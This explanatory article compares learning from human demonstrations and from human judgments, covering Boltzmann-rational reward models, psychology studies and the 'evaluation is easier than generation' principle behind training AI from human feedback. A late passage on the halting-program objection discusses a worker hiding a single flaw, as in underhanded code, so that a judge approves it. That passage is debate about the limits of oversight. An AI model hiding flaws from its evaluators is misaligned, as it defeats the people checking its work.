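# Why human demonstrations are often worse than human judgments

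## What are demonstrations and judgments, and what does it mean for one to be worse?

People teach machines mainly by demonstrating the behavior they want or by judging behavior that already exists. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, describe a user who steers a robot arm with a joystick to carry a cup of coffee across a table. In the version they tested, the joystick moved along two axes and the arm had seven joints, so keeping the cup level took a long series of small adjustments that an ordinary user could not manage. The cup tilts on every attempt. Yet if the same user watches two recordings of the arm, one with a small spill and one with a large spill, they can quickly pick the better run without any joystick skill.

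A *demonstration* is behavior that a person produces to show a machine what to do, such as the user's joystick movements. A *judgment* is a person's evaluation of behavior already produced. It can be a score, say from 1 to 10, or a *comparison*, which picks the better of two behaviors.

A *trajectory* is one complete run of behavior, as a sequence of situations and actions. A *policy* is the rule a machine uses to choose its next action. A *reward function* gives each trajectory a number for how good it is. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) uses a common simple form, a weighted sum of measurable features. For a robot arm reaching toward a target, the features might be its distance to the target, its height above the table and its distance to an obstacle. Learning what the person wants then means learning the weights.

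Machines learn from demonstrations in two standard ways. *Imitation learning* trains a policy to copy them. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function that would explain the demonstrated behavior, and a machine can then train to maximize that reward. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, describe the difference as learning "how" an expert solves a task versus "why" the expert acts that way.

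### The Boltzmann-rational model

To infer a reward from what people do, a learner needs some assumption about how their choices relate to their wishes. The usual one is the Boltzmann-rational model. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that a single formula of this kind covers demonstrations, comparisons and a good many other sorts of feedback. The person picks an option c from a set of options C, the *choice set*, with probability

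P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

where r is the person's reward function and the sum runs over every option c′ in C. Better options are exponentially likelier, but no option is impossible.

The number β, called the rationality coefficient, sets how reliably the person chooses well. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β grows toward infinity, the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1. If one run is worth one point more than another, a person with β = 1 picks the better run 73 percent of the time, and a person with β = 5 picks it more than 99 percent of the time. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, point out that researchers often leave β at 1, or fix one value for every type of feedback, even though a demonstration can be much harder to give than a comparison.

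Jeon and colleagues offer one justification for the Boltzmann rule. If all we know about a person is how far their choices fall short of the best option on average, the Boltzmann rule has the highest entropy of all the probability distributions that fit this fact, so it adds no further assumption about *how* the person falls short. A larger shortfall corresponds to a smaller β. In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, Pitis (2026) derives the same rule from axioms, mainly the requirement that the relative odds of two options stay the same when other options are added or removed. Pitis still calls the rule the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning.

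In a comparison, the choice set is known, because it contains only the two runs the person has just watched, ξ₁ and ξ₂. Under the formula, the probability that the person prefers the first is exp(β · r(ξ₁)) divided by the sum of exp(β · r(ξ₁)) and exp(β · r(ξ₂)).

A person giving a demonstration, by contrast, is not shown a set of options. Jeon and colleagues treat the demonstration as a choice from an implicit set, which contains every trajectory the person could have produced. (A correction, such as a push on a robot's arm, also fits the formula once some rule translates the push into a full trajectory.) A demonstration is therefore very informative, because the person seems to have preferred one trajectory to thousands of others. It is also risky, as Jeon and colleagues note, because the learner cannot observe the implicit set and may be wrong about what it contains.

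In practice, most methods include everything the *machine* could do in the set, so they treat a demonstration as nearly the best of all possible behavior. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) make this assumption in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, where they define demonstrations as optimal with respect to the person's "internal" reward function. The assumption is false for the user with the joystick, who cannot make the arm keep the cup level even though the arm is capable of it.

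### The performance–judgment gap

Three things are easy to run together here: what a person wants, what a person would approve, and what a person manages to do. The *performance–judgment gap* measures the distance between the last two. It is the difference in task reward between the behavior a person would judge best and the behavior that person demonstrates:

gap = r_task(ξ_judged) − r_task(ξ_demonstrated)

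*Task reward* measures only how well a run does the job, not how tiring it was to produce. In the coffee case, it might be the share of coffee still in the cup at the end. A user who would judge a full cup best but delivers a cup only a quarter full has a gap of 0.75. The gap can also be zero, or negative if the person's judgment is mistaken.

"Worse" here describes the behavior, not how much a machine can learn from it. Bıyık and colleagues observe that comparing two runs gives at most one bit of information, while a demonstration also conveys the style and timing of the motion. Which is more informative depends on how well people perform. In simulations that used the same rationality parameter β for both, Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations were more informative when β was high and comparisons were when it was low. A noisy demonstrator picks from a huge set of options, most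 of which reveal little about the reward, while a well-chosen pair leaves the uninformative options out.

The gap has three main sources, and they often occur together.

A person with **limited skill** can know what a good run looks like and be unable to produce one. In *How Should We Teach Robots?* (Vanc, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), eight people taught a robot arm three tasks by guiding it with their hands, by joystick and by hand gestures. The researchers then replayed each recorded motion to test it. On a task that required touching a probe to a small measurement point, 83 percent of replays succeeded after hand guidance and 72 percent after gestures. For wrapping a cable around a fixture, the figures were 58 and 49 percent. Participants presumably had the same idea of a wrapped cable whichever input method they used. Most failures were problems such as slipped grasps and imprecise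 alignment, and few came from misunderstanding the goal. The replay may have caused some of the errors, but that would not explain why success varied with the input method.

A demonstrator's skill includes paying attention. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, start from the observation that someone teaching a robot to carry a knife through a kitchen may keep it well away from the stove but sometimes forget to keep it away from people. The demonstrations then give good information about avoiding the stove but misleading information about avoiding people.

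People sometimes give a worse demonstration than they could because a better one takes more effort. Merker and colleagues compared workload ratings from two groups of twelve people, one that answered comparison questions and one that gave new demonstrations by moving the robot arm by hand. Physical demand averaged 3.8 for the comparisons and 31.7 for the demonstrations. Overall workload was also lower for comparisons, 17.4 against 24.2, but that difference was not statistically significant, so the clear saving was in physical rather than mental effort. The extra effort gives people a reason to settle for a worse demonstration, though it doesn't prove that they do. A learner can model this by subtracting an effort term from the task reward in the person's reward function.

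**Mistaken beliefs about the system** can make a demonstration worse, because the person acts sensibly for a machine that works differently from the real one. In a user study in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (2023), people steered a robot arm whose software biased the motion of its gripper along one axis. Someone who hasn't yet noticed the bias will steer as if the gripper went where they pointed it, and miss. The study is based on the premise that people control a robot better as they come to understand it, so this part of the gap should shrink with practice.

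### Why random noise is a poor description

The Boltzmann-rational model treats all of these failures as uniform random noise around the best option, not as systematic bias. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) makes this assumption explicit for people who compare AI outputs. A trembling hand fits the assumption, but most of the other failures do not.

When a person lacks the skill to carry out the best trajectory, its true probability is close to zero, yet the Boltzmann formula makes it the most likely demonstration. This affects inference as well as prediction. According to *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality is guaranteed to find the optimal behavior, given enough data, only if people take the optimal actions most often. Averaging over many demonstrations does not cancel the errors people make to save effort,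 because those errors go in one direction, toward whatever is easier. A mistaken belief produces the same error repeatedly until the person learns better, and the formula does not model that learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) explains that Boltzmann rationality describes an inability to optimize the reward, and that modeling a learner requires a further assumption about how the person's estimates improve.

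*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) illustrates a problem with the standard model using a commuter who takes route A to work four days in a row, although route B is the shortest. If the learner already knows that the commuter wants a short walk, the model still predicts route B for day five with high confidence, because it treats each day's choice as independent. People's choices are more consistent than this because of habit, muscle memory or a fixed bias.

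Lowering β makes the learner trust the person less, which helps up to a point. Ghosal and colleagues estimated β by asking for feedback on a reward that the learner already knew, then used the estimate to infer unknown rewards. The fitted β gave better results than the default of 1 with simulated people who thought too little about the future. It gave no improvement with simulated people who overrated their chances of a good outcome, which is a mistaken belief about the system. They also found that setting β too low does little harm, while setting it too high can do serious damage, because the probability that the model gives to a choice that is suboptimal under the true reward falls exponentially as β rises.

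### What happens to a machine that learns from flawed runs

The quality of the demonstrations roughly limits how well a machine that copies them can perform. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis stress that an imitation learner is not in general meant to outperform its expert, and that flawed experts can pass on their errors. *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026) describes a common "skill-gap" in which policies trained on remotely steered demonstrations do worse than the demonstrations. If a user spills three quarters of the coffee while demonstrating, a robot that copies them will probably spill at least that much.

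Inverse reinforcement learning can in principle do better than the demonstrator, because a reward function also scores trajectories that nobody has shown. But the learned reward has to be right, and a wrong assumption about which trajectories the user could choose from can reverse it. Jonnavittula and Losey show this with the coffee cup. Suppose that the best this user can do is spill 75 percent, and that the learner initially assigns equal probability to two explanations: the user wants a full cup, or the user wants the coffee on the floor. For illustration, let there be five possible runs, which spill 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent. The reward is the share left in the cup if the user wants a full cup and the share spilled if the user wants the coffee on the floor, and β is 4. The user demonstrates the 75 percent run once.

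| Runs in the assumed choice set | Probability of this run if the user wants a full cup | Probability if the user wants a spill | Resulting belief in "wants a full cup" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 3% | 23% | 12% |
| Only the two this user can produce (75% and 100%) | 73% | 27% | 73% |

The demonstration is the same in both rows. Compared with all five runs, it looks like a strange choice for someone who wants the coffee to stay in the cup, so the learner concludes that the user meant to spill. Compared with only the two runs the user could produce, it is the more careful choice. More data makes the learner's error in the first case worse. After five such demonstrations, the odds in favor of deliberate spilling exceed 20,000 to 1.

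Real learners usually fail for more than one reason. Bıyık and colleagues asked 15 people to teach a physical robot arm to reach a target while avoiding a block and staying low over the table. Each person trained one robot with five demonstrations, steered from a keyboard, and another with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. Many struggled with the keyboard ("I had a hard time controlling the robot", one wrote). In many cases the robot that learned from demonstrations alone did not even try to reach the target. The inferred reward often put too much weight on avoiding the block, and in one of the test scenes the block stood closer to the arm than it had in training. Bıyık and colleagues attributed this largely to overfitting to the training scene, so clumsy steering does not fully explain the failures. The participants significantly preferred the robot that had also learned from their comparisons,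 though they did not rate it as easier to train.

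## Why can people recognize good behavior they cannot produce?

In work by Bıyık and colleagues, participants had trouble steering a robot arm from a keyboard, but they could still say which of two runs they preferred. Similarly, most people notice a wrong note that they could not have sung correctly themselves. This gap has several causes. Psychologists have studied most of them one at a time, and far more often with puzzles, drawings and singing than with robots. Their results show that the causes are real, but not how much each one contributes when someone steers a robot.

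### Searching and checking

The letters Y, R, O, N, J, E and U can be arranged to spell one English word. Seven different letters have 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 5,040 possible orders. Someone who tried a new order every second would need about 42 minutes on average to find the word, and 84 minutes at worst. Someone who is told the answer, "journey", can check it in a second or two.

People solving a seven-letter anagram skip most of the 5,040 possible orders. Someone who guesses that the word ends in "-ney" has only 24 orders left to consider for the other four letters. Producing an answer is largely a matter of narrowing the search like this, a skill the checker doesn't need. The checker's advantage also grows with the size of the problem. Ten different letters have 3,628,800 orders, but the checker has only three more letters to read. Steering a robot involves a search too. A joystick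 with four directions allows about a trillion sequences of movements over 20 moments. Unlike in an anagram, many of them would work, but the user still has to find one, while a judge only has to watch the one that happened.

Some answers are much easier to check than to find, which the AI researcher Jason Wei calls the asymmetry of verification in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*. His examples include sudoku and crosswords. Psychologists who study insight use a similar puzzle, in which people look for a word that goes with each of three others, such as cottage, blue and goat. Finding "cheese" can take a while, but checking it is quick. In *Problem Solving as an Encoding Task*, Kizilirmak, Wiegmann and Richardson-Klavehn (2016) had people try some puzzles of this type and showed them the answer when they failed. For other puzzles, people read the answer without trying first.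 On a later test, people did best on the puzzles they had solved before and worst on those they had failed and then seen the answer to, presumably in part because the failed puzzles were the hardest. Still, seeing the right answer did not reliably enable people to produce it later.

Some answers are hard to recognize without an explanation. In the Wason selection task, a reasoning puzzle, people see four cards and a rule such as "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". They must choose exactly the cards that could prove the rule false. If the cards show E, K, 4 and 7, the right choice is E and 7. According to *Due deference to denialism*, a philosophical article on why people reject scientific findings, about 10 percent of people solve the task alone, compared with about 70 percent in groups whose members exchange reasons.

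Seeing the reasons for an answer seems to matter more than seeing the answer. In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, Trouche, Sander and Mercier gave individuals arguments against their own answers to reasoning problems, and many switched to the correct answer. In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier found that a counterintuitive correct answer spread through large groups when people could discuss it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers. The improvement groups make on the Wason task is also unusually large. Groups improved only modestly on syllogisms in the two studies of *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning*.

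People also check other people's work more strictly than their own. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, asked participants to write arguments for their answers to reasoning problems and then to evaluate arguments presented as other participants', one of which was secretly their own. Among the people who did not notice, 56 percent in one experiment and 58 percent in another rejected their own argument. Business Insider's account of the study adds that this group's share of correct answers rose from 41 to 62 percent in one experiment and from 43 to 64 percent in the other. Because the person and the argument were the same both times, this part of the difference between doing and judging comes from how critically people look, not from what they are able to do. The figures leave out everyone who spotted the trick, about half the participants or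 more, who may have been the more careful readers.

### Recalling and recognizing

People who cannot recall an actor's name often recognize it as soon as they hear it, because matching something to a memory is easier than retrieving the memory without help.

*Drawings of real-world scenes during free recall* (Bainbridge, Hall and Baker, 2019) measured recall and recognition in the same 30 people. They studied 30 photographs of scenes such as kitchens and golf courses for ten seconds each, then spent 11 minutes on an unrelated number task. Next they drew every scene they could remember, 12.1 on average. Cues, such as a bed for the bedroom, brought back another 5.7, which suggests that people remembered more scenes than they could recall unaided. Finally, they picked out the original photographs from a mix that included 30 new ones of the same kinds of place. How well people recalled a particular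 photograph was unrelated to how well they recognized it, so recognition does not seem to be just an easier version of recall.

People leave objects out of their drawings even when they don't have to remember them, presumably because drawing everything is slow and hard. When another 24 people drew the scenes with the photographs in front of them, their drawings contained only 51.5 percent of the objects, compared with 37.4 percent for the drawings from memory.

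Recognition gets harder when the options are similar. Blake, Nazarian and Castel (2015), in *The Apple of the mind's eye*, asked 85 students to draw the Apple logo from memory, and one drew it perfectly. The students then looked at eight versions that differed in the side of the bite, the direction of the leaf and the shape of the bottom edge. 47 percent picked the real one, compared with the 12.5 percent expected from guessing.

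Comparing one perfect drawing with the 47 percent who chose correctly exaggerates the difference, because the drawings had to meet 14 criteria and the choice involved only three features. Across all the drawings, including those of 26 students in a follow-up experiment, 59 percent had the bite on the correct side, 48 percent had the leaf the right way round and 50 percent had the right sort of bottom edge. If these were independent, about 14 percent of drawings would have had all three. That is still lower than the 47 percent for recognition, but the gap is much smaller.

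The students in the follow-up also misjudged their own ability. Their average confidence rating was 8.6 out of 10 before drawing and 5.5 afterwards. A demonstrator may likewise not know that a demonstration will go badly until they try it.

Making something can also help its maker recognize it. Vallée-Tourangeau and Ross, in *Externalizing Imagery* (2025), read instructions to 29 students for building three figures in their heads. One figure starts as a tall, thin rectangle with a short line sticking out of the bottom. The listener turns it upside down and adds a teardrop that touches the line, which makes a candle. The students had ten seconds to name each object, 30 seconds to draw it, and then a second chance to name it. They named the object before drawing it in 42 percent of the 87 attempts, only after drawing it in 29 percent, and never in the other 29 percent. Vallée-Tourangeau and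 Ross call it "outsight" when someone can name the object only after drawing it.

In half of the attempts where students had failed to name the figure in their heads, they could name it after drawing it. Since they could draw the figure, they already had all the information they needed, but they did not recognize it until they saw it on paper. They rated their surprise at 70 out of 100, compared with 20 when they had named the figure in their heads. The study was small, and no group got the extra 30 seconds without a pencil, so time to think may account for some of the effect. If the effect holds more generally, people may see what is wrong with their own attempt only once it is finished and they can judge it.

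### Moving and timing

A performer also has to turn a correct idea into movement. Singing is a good test case because researchers can measure a sung note exactly. In *Singing ability is rooted in vocal-motor control of pitch*, Hutchins, Larrouy-Maestri and Peretz (2014) tested 22 people with little or no musical training. Each person recorded notes in their own voice, then tried to match them both by singing and by pressing a touch-sensitive strip, the "slider". The slider played back the same recording at a higher or lower pitch depending on where they pressed. Pressing a strip takes little muscular skill, so the slider mostly tests how well people hear pitch.

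The average error was 13 cents with the slider and 38 cents with the voice. (A cent is one hundredth of a semitone, the step between neighboring piano keys.) Five of the 22 people missed by more than 50 cents on average when they sang. Only one person, not among those five, did so with the slider. Two of the same researchers had run an earlier experiment with a synthetic voice as the target. *A Frog in your throat or in your ear?* (2012), a summary from BRAMS, their Montreal laboratory, reports that the nonmusicians in that experiment were 97 percent accurate with the slider and 59 percent accurate with the voice.

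Random muscle noise does not fully explain why singers miss notes they can recognize. The singers tended to go flat on high notes and sharp on low ones, so some of the error was systematic. If the errors were purely random, a singer could keep trying and stop at a note that sounded right. But Hutchins and colleagues' singers made about one attempt per note, compared with almost 11 on the slider, and in the earlier experiment accuracy did not change over as many as 20 attempts.

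Other researchers blame the step between hearing a note and choosing the muscle command for it. Pfordresher and Brown found that 10 to 15 percent of participants sang at least a semitone off, yet heard differences in pitch as accurately as good singers did. The Montreal results are consistent with both explanations. Of 31 nonmusicians in the earlier study, six could match notes with the slider but not with their voice, which suggests poor muscle control. Another 11 could match notes with the slider and sing back their own recorded voice, but could not match the synthetic voice by singing, which suggests trouble translating one kind of sound into another. Better judgment doesn't necessarily fix either problem. *The Linked Dual Representation model of vocal perception and production* describes an experiment in which training improved people's ability to hear small pitch changes but not to sing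 them.

People also need roughly a fifth of a second to react to something they see, so a user who notices the coffee cup tilting responds to where it was a moment ago. The correction may overshoot and need another correction. An observer reacts just as slowly, but that delay doesn't affect the cup.

A performer also has to act in the moment, and many people think of the right reply an hour after the argument has ended. A judge can wait or look again. The slider gave people some of this freedom, since they could press as often as they liked and only the last press counted, which probably explains part of their accuracy. A judge can sometimes decline to answer, too. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), contractors compared pairs of short video clips of a machine's behavior and could mark a pair as impossible to compare, in which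 case the learner ignored it. A person holding a joystick can't abstain, because the run continues even if they do nothing.

### Skill that people cannot call up on request

Much skill is *tacit*, meaning people can use it but cannot put it into words. Blake and colleagues cite research showing that people have poor explicit memory for the layout of the computer keyboards, telephone keypads and elevator buttons they use every day. A typist can press the right key while typing and still be unable to point to it on a blank diagram.

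People sometimes have a skill but cannot use it on request. Greenspon (2025) cites evidence that poor singers typically control their vocal pitch normally when they are not imitating anything. But they cannot apply that control to a particular note on request. People asked for a demonstration may have the same trouble, because they must give one specific performance, on an unfamiliar device, at a set time.

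Judging also relies on tacit knowledge, but the judge doesn't have to put that knowledge into words or perform the behavior. People who could not write down what distinguishes a cat from a dog can still label thousands of photographs correctly, and a machine can learn from the labels. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) use this comparison in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* to argue that a machine could also learn what a person wants, even though the person understands it only implicitly.

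### The principle that evaluation is easier than generation

Leike and colleagues base a training plan on the assumption that, for many tasks, "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". By "easier" they mean that evaluation takes less labor or effort, or fewer insights. They also suggest an analogy with computational complexity theory, which studies how much computation a problem requires. In their plan, a person gives feedback on a machine's behavior, and a *reward model* learns to predict that feedback. The machine then trains by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error aimed at a higher reward, with the model supplying the reward. They conclude that, if the assumption holds, people can train machines to do tasks that people could not do themselves.

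Leike and colleagues say that imitating a person's behavior does not typically lead to strongly superhuman performance. They attribute this to the *credit assignment problem*, which is the difficulty of working out which past actions led to an outcome. A demonstrator has to solve this problem, at least roughly, to know what to do. A judge only has to look at the outcome, and the machine then works out through reinforcement learning which actions produced it.

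Christiano and colleagues had already built a system of this kind. They pointed out that imitation learning and inverse reinforcement learning do not directly apply to behavior that people find difficult to demonstrate, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human one. Their system repeated three steps:

1. The machine acted, and trained to increase the reward that the current reward model predicted.
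2. The system picked pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and a person chose the better clip. An average choice took three to five seconds.
3. The reward model adjusted to fit all the choices so far. It used the Boltzmann formula for two runs, plus an assumption that people answer at random 10 percent of the time.

A simulated one-legged robot learned to do a series of backflips from 900 human comparisons, collected in less than an hour. People can't demonstrate the movement because they don't have a body like the robot's, but they can see whether it has flipped over.

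Human judgment can help train a machine to perform better than it usually does. Suppose the machine succeeds in one attempt out of ten. If it makes 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. A person who can recognize success picks it out, training makes similar behavior more common, and the next round starts from a better level. The data contain only the machine's attempts, so the person doesn't need to be good at the task.

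Jan Leike, who worked on both papers and was by then at OpenAI, summarized the principle as "evaluation is easier than generation" in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). Most of the essay's examples come from everyday life. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in. Shoppers can compare smartphones without knowing how to build one. Employers spend far less time assessing work than employees spend doing it, but if their assessments were uninformative, promotions would be close to random. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike added the example of a programmer who can confirm a bug much more easily after someone points to the faulty line. This resembles the Wason result, where people needed the reasons as well as the answer.

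The essay's most quantitative example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Leike estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and 12 hours to review, with four reviewers spending three hours each. Yet separate committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77 percent of the time. That agreement is weaker evidence of good judgment than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5 percent of the time, and two committees can agree and both be wrong.

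For human judgments to take a machine past human performance, four things have to be true:

1. People can tell better behavior from worse at the level the machine has reached, including levels that no person can perform at. This is easy for a backflip. It is harder for a long argument or a large program, and Leike grants that some things, such as signatures, are easier to produce than to check.
2. A learner can work out what people want from a number of judgments that they can afford to give. Leike and colleagues list this as a separate assumption. Christiano and colleagues' contractors gave feedback on less than 1 percent of the machine's interactions with its environment.
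3. The machine can find good behavior by itself. Judges can only rank what they see, so the machine has to do the searching that they are spared, and it needs a setting such as a simulator where failed attempts cost little.
4. Judges notice the flaws that matter. Most listeners do not notice that a voice is out of tune until it is about 50 cents off, according to Hutchins and colleagues, although they notice errors of 20 to 30 cents in an instrument. A singing machine that learned only from those listeners' verdicts would have little reason to get closer than 50 cents.

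## When is judging no easier than doing?

Judging is easier than doing only if the judge can see what is wrong. People seem to learn to notice some flaws mainly by practicing the task themselves, and in those cases a poor performer will also be a poor judge.

### Basketball players, coaches and journalists

Aglioti, Cesari and colleagues (2008), in *Action anticipation and motor resonance in elite basketball players*, showed video clips of free throws to ten elite players, ten novices, and ten people who watched as much basketball as the players but did not play (five coaches and five sports journalists). Half of the shots went in. Each clip stopped at one of ten points, between 426 and 1,623 milliseconds after it began. Viewers then answered "in", "out" or "I don't know". The ball left the shooter's hand at 781 milliseconds, so viewers of the shorter clips could judge only from the shooter's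 body.

| Group | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Correct when they made a prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 67% | 4% | 29% | 95% |
| Coaches and journalists | 44% | 17% | 39% | 72% |
| Novices | 40% | 10% | 49% | 80% |

The coaches and journalists were not reliably better than the novices at predicting shots, despite having watched a lot of basketball. The players were already ahead before the ball left the shooter's hand, so Aglioti and colleagues concluded that players predicted the result from the shooter's body movements.

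The players had an advantage only while the result was still uncertain. In the two longest clips, when the ball was close to the basket, the other groups' errors fell to about zero. Almost anyone can judge the outcome of a free throw, but judging the process, which here means telling a good shot from a bad one while it is still under way, was much easier for people who could play. People who train machines often have to judge a process. Christiano and colleagues' contractors compared clips of one to two seconds, which can end before the result is visible.

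Other researchers have not always found this early advantage. In *The effects of sport expertise and shot results*, Li and Feng (2020) had 88 men judge every shot as "made" or "missed". Thirty were college players, 28 were recreational players and 30 had never trained in any sport. The groups did about equally well until the ball was falling toward the basket, when the college players were right 71 percent of the time and the non-athletes 59 percent. When the clip stopped at the top of the ball's flight, they were right 52 and 53 percent of the time, which is close to guessing.

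Li and Feng suggest that the "I don't know" option explains the disagreement. A novice who chooses it gets no credit, while a player who guesses is sometimes right. But guessing more should also produce more wrong answers, and the players in the earlier experiment gave the fewest. Two other differences may matter more. The earlier players were elite athletes, and Li and Feng used still photographs at six per second, which may have left out small movements a player would notice.

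Rugby makes it easier to separate playing from watching, because only one or two players in a squad of 22 take place kicks, and their teammates see those kicks all the time. Paolini, Bazzini and colleagues (2023), in *Kicking in or kicking out?*, showed 125 people videos of kicks that stopped a fifth of a second after the foot met the ball. Kickers predicted the result better than people who did not play rugby, but they reliably outperformed their teammates only when the camera was behind the kicker. The advantage was also small, since the kickers' average score corresponds to about 54 percent correct for someone with no bias toward either answer. In an analysis of 52 of the players, which as a whole fell just short of statistical significance, those who had taken more kicks predicted better, while the number of matches they had watched made no measurable difference.

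Practice teaches people, among other things, where to look. Harrison, Giesel and Hesse (2023), in *Action Perception in Athletes*, asked 20 sprinters and 20 other people whether two clips of the same athlete were identical. The sprinters were more accurate, even when the athlete was only walking. The most useful clue was the distance between the athlete's landing foot and a line on the track, and sprinters gained more from using it. In a follow-up, some non-sprinters saw only the lower half of the body, which contained the clue, and still did not reliably find it.

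People can also learn where to look by training as judges. According to *Gaze behavior of gymnastics judges*, judges with a higher license were better at scoring gymnasts than judges with a lower one, while being able to perform the skill themselves made no difference. *Professional Experience Moderates Behavioral Performance and Sensorimotor-Related Cortical Activity During Scoring Decision-Making* (2026) reports that expert judges of aerobic gymnastics scored more accurately than less experienced ones, but the two groups also differed in age, so experience may not fully explain the difference.

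Skilled performers also have biases. In *Outcome prediction abilities of basketball players shooting free throws* (Junge-Bornholt, Wachsmann and colleagues, 2025), 19 experienced players each took 500 free throws. On every second throw, goggles blocked the player's view as the ball left the hand, and the player called "hit" or "miss". The players' calls were more accurate than chance but biased toward "hit". Demonstrators who rate their own demonstrations may also be too generous.

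### Grading other people's answers

In tasks that depend on knowledge, the same gap can spoil both a person's work and their judgment. Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, gave 84 Cornell students a 20-question grammar test. Weeks later, the 17 with the lowest scores and the 19 with the highest each graded five other students' tests. The high scorers' grades correlated with the true scores at 0.66 on average, compared with 0.37 for the low scorers. The low scorers' grades were off by about 3.5 questions per test, and the high scorers' by about 1.8.

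The type of test probably made this effect larger than it would be elsewhere. Each question had an underlined phrase and four possible rewordings, so taking the test already meant judging which option was best. Students didn't have to come up with an answer themselves, which is the work a judge is usually spared. A student who believes a wrong option is right will make the same mistake when taking the test and when grading it. Essay graders have more of an advantage, because writing an essay takes much more than choosing between finished versions.

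Kruger and Dunning also tested whether teaching people a skill improves their judgment. They gave 140 students ten problems based on the Wason selection task, a card puzzle that most people fail when working alone. Students in the bottom quarter solved an average of 0.3 problems and thought they had solved 5.5. Half of all the students then got a short training packet on the logic involved, and everyone marked each of their own answers right or wrong. Bottom-quarter students marked an average of 9.3 of their ten answers accurately if they had the training, and 3.5 if they did not.

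Other psychologists have challenged the paper's best-known claim, that the least skilled people overestimate themselves because they cannot see their own failings. In *Skill and self-knowledge* (2022), McIntosh, Moore and colleagues gave 151 people reasoning puzzles and asked after each answer how confident they were. They concluded that the overestimation is mostly a statistical artifact. People are bad at estimating their own scores, so their estimates tend toward the middle of the scale, which is too high for anyone near the bottom. The weaker solvers were appropriately less confident than the stronger ones.

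But McIntosh and colleagues also found that weaker solvers were worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, because they had less information. This is consistent with the grading result, which is the part that matters for people who judge a machine's work. It doesn't test that result directly, since the participants judged only their own work.

Kruger and Dunning did not expect people who perform poorly to judge poorly in every field. They pointed out that basketball coaches understand the game without being able to dunk, and that art appraisers can evaluate calligraphy they could not produce. But the coaches and journalists who watched free throws knew a great deal about basketball and were still slower than players to see that a shot was going wrong.

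### The halting-program objection

Jan Leike's principle that evaluation is easier than generation also faces a theoretical objection. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, gave a counterexample from computer science. A program *halts* if it eventually finishes instead of running forever.

1. Someone has to produce a program that halts. This is trivial, since a program that prints "hello" and stops will do.
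2. A judge has to take any program they are given and work out whether it halts.
3. No general method can do this. Suppose a checker existed that always gave the right answer. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on itself and does the opposite, so that it loops forever if the checker predicts that it will halt, and halts if the checker predicts that it will loop. The checker is wrong about this program whatever it predicts, so it cannot exist.

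A judge who runs the program and waits will get an answer only if the program stops. If it is still running after a year, it might stop the next day or never.

People who defend the principle reply that a judge only has to check the program in front of them, so they don't need a method that works for every program. A programmer who wants approval can write a program that obviously halts, and the judge can send back any program that is hard to assess. Similarly, if the job is to make a pile of sand more than six inches tall, checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take very precise instruments, but the judge can ask for a taller pile.

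Skeptics argue that relying on human judgment works only if the worker is trying to help. Someone who wants a bad program accepted will look for one that seems fine, and the judge will not think to reject it. Because a single flaw can make a program insecure, an attacker needs to hide only one.

Defenders respond that the judge can get help, since even a flaw that is hard to find is usually easy to confirm once someone points it out. Their example is the Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants hide malicious behavior in innocent-looking code. Laypeople can often recognize the trick quickly when somebody explains it. Skeptics reply that nobody would hear about a flaw too subtle to confirm, so a lack of known examples proves little. They add that juries are often unreliable even though each side's lawyer can point out the holes in the other's case. In software, a person who claims to have found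 a security hole can prove it by using it to break in. Most legal arguments can't be tested this way, so the answer probably differs between fields.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth later guessed that he and Paul Christiano, who led the work on training machines from comparisons, disagree because Christiano thinks verification is generally "easy" in some sense. That is a stronger claim than that verification is easier than generation, and defenders of Christiano's view say they need only the weaker claim. For example, if a task takes 1,000 hours to do and 100 hours to check, checking is easier, but a paid rater with ten minutes will still often misjudge the result.

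If a task has only one right answer, a person who can do it can judge someone else's attempt by doing the task and comparing the results. Judging a sudoku with one solution is therefore never much harder than solving it. Comparing results doesn't help when there are many different good answers. For example, writing a program that halts doesn't help you determine whether someone else's program halts.

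### What P versus NP covers

People often support the principle with an analogy to P versus NP, an open question in theoretical computer science. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. Every problem in P is also in NP. Most researchers believe that some problems in NP are not in P, which would make them much harder to solve than to check, but as of December 2026 nobody had proved it.

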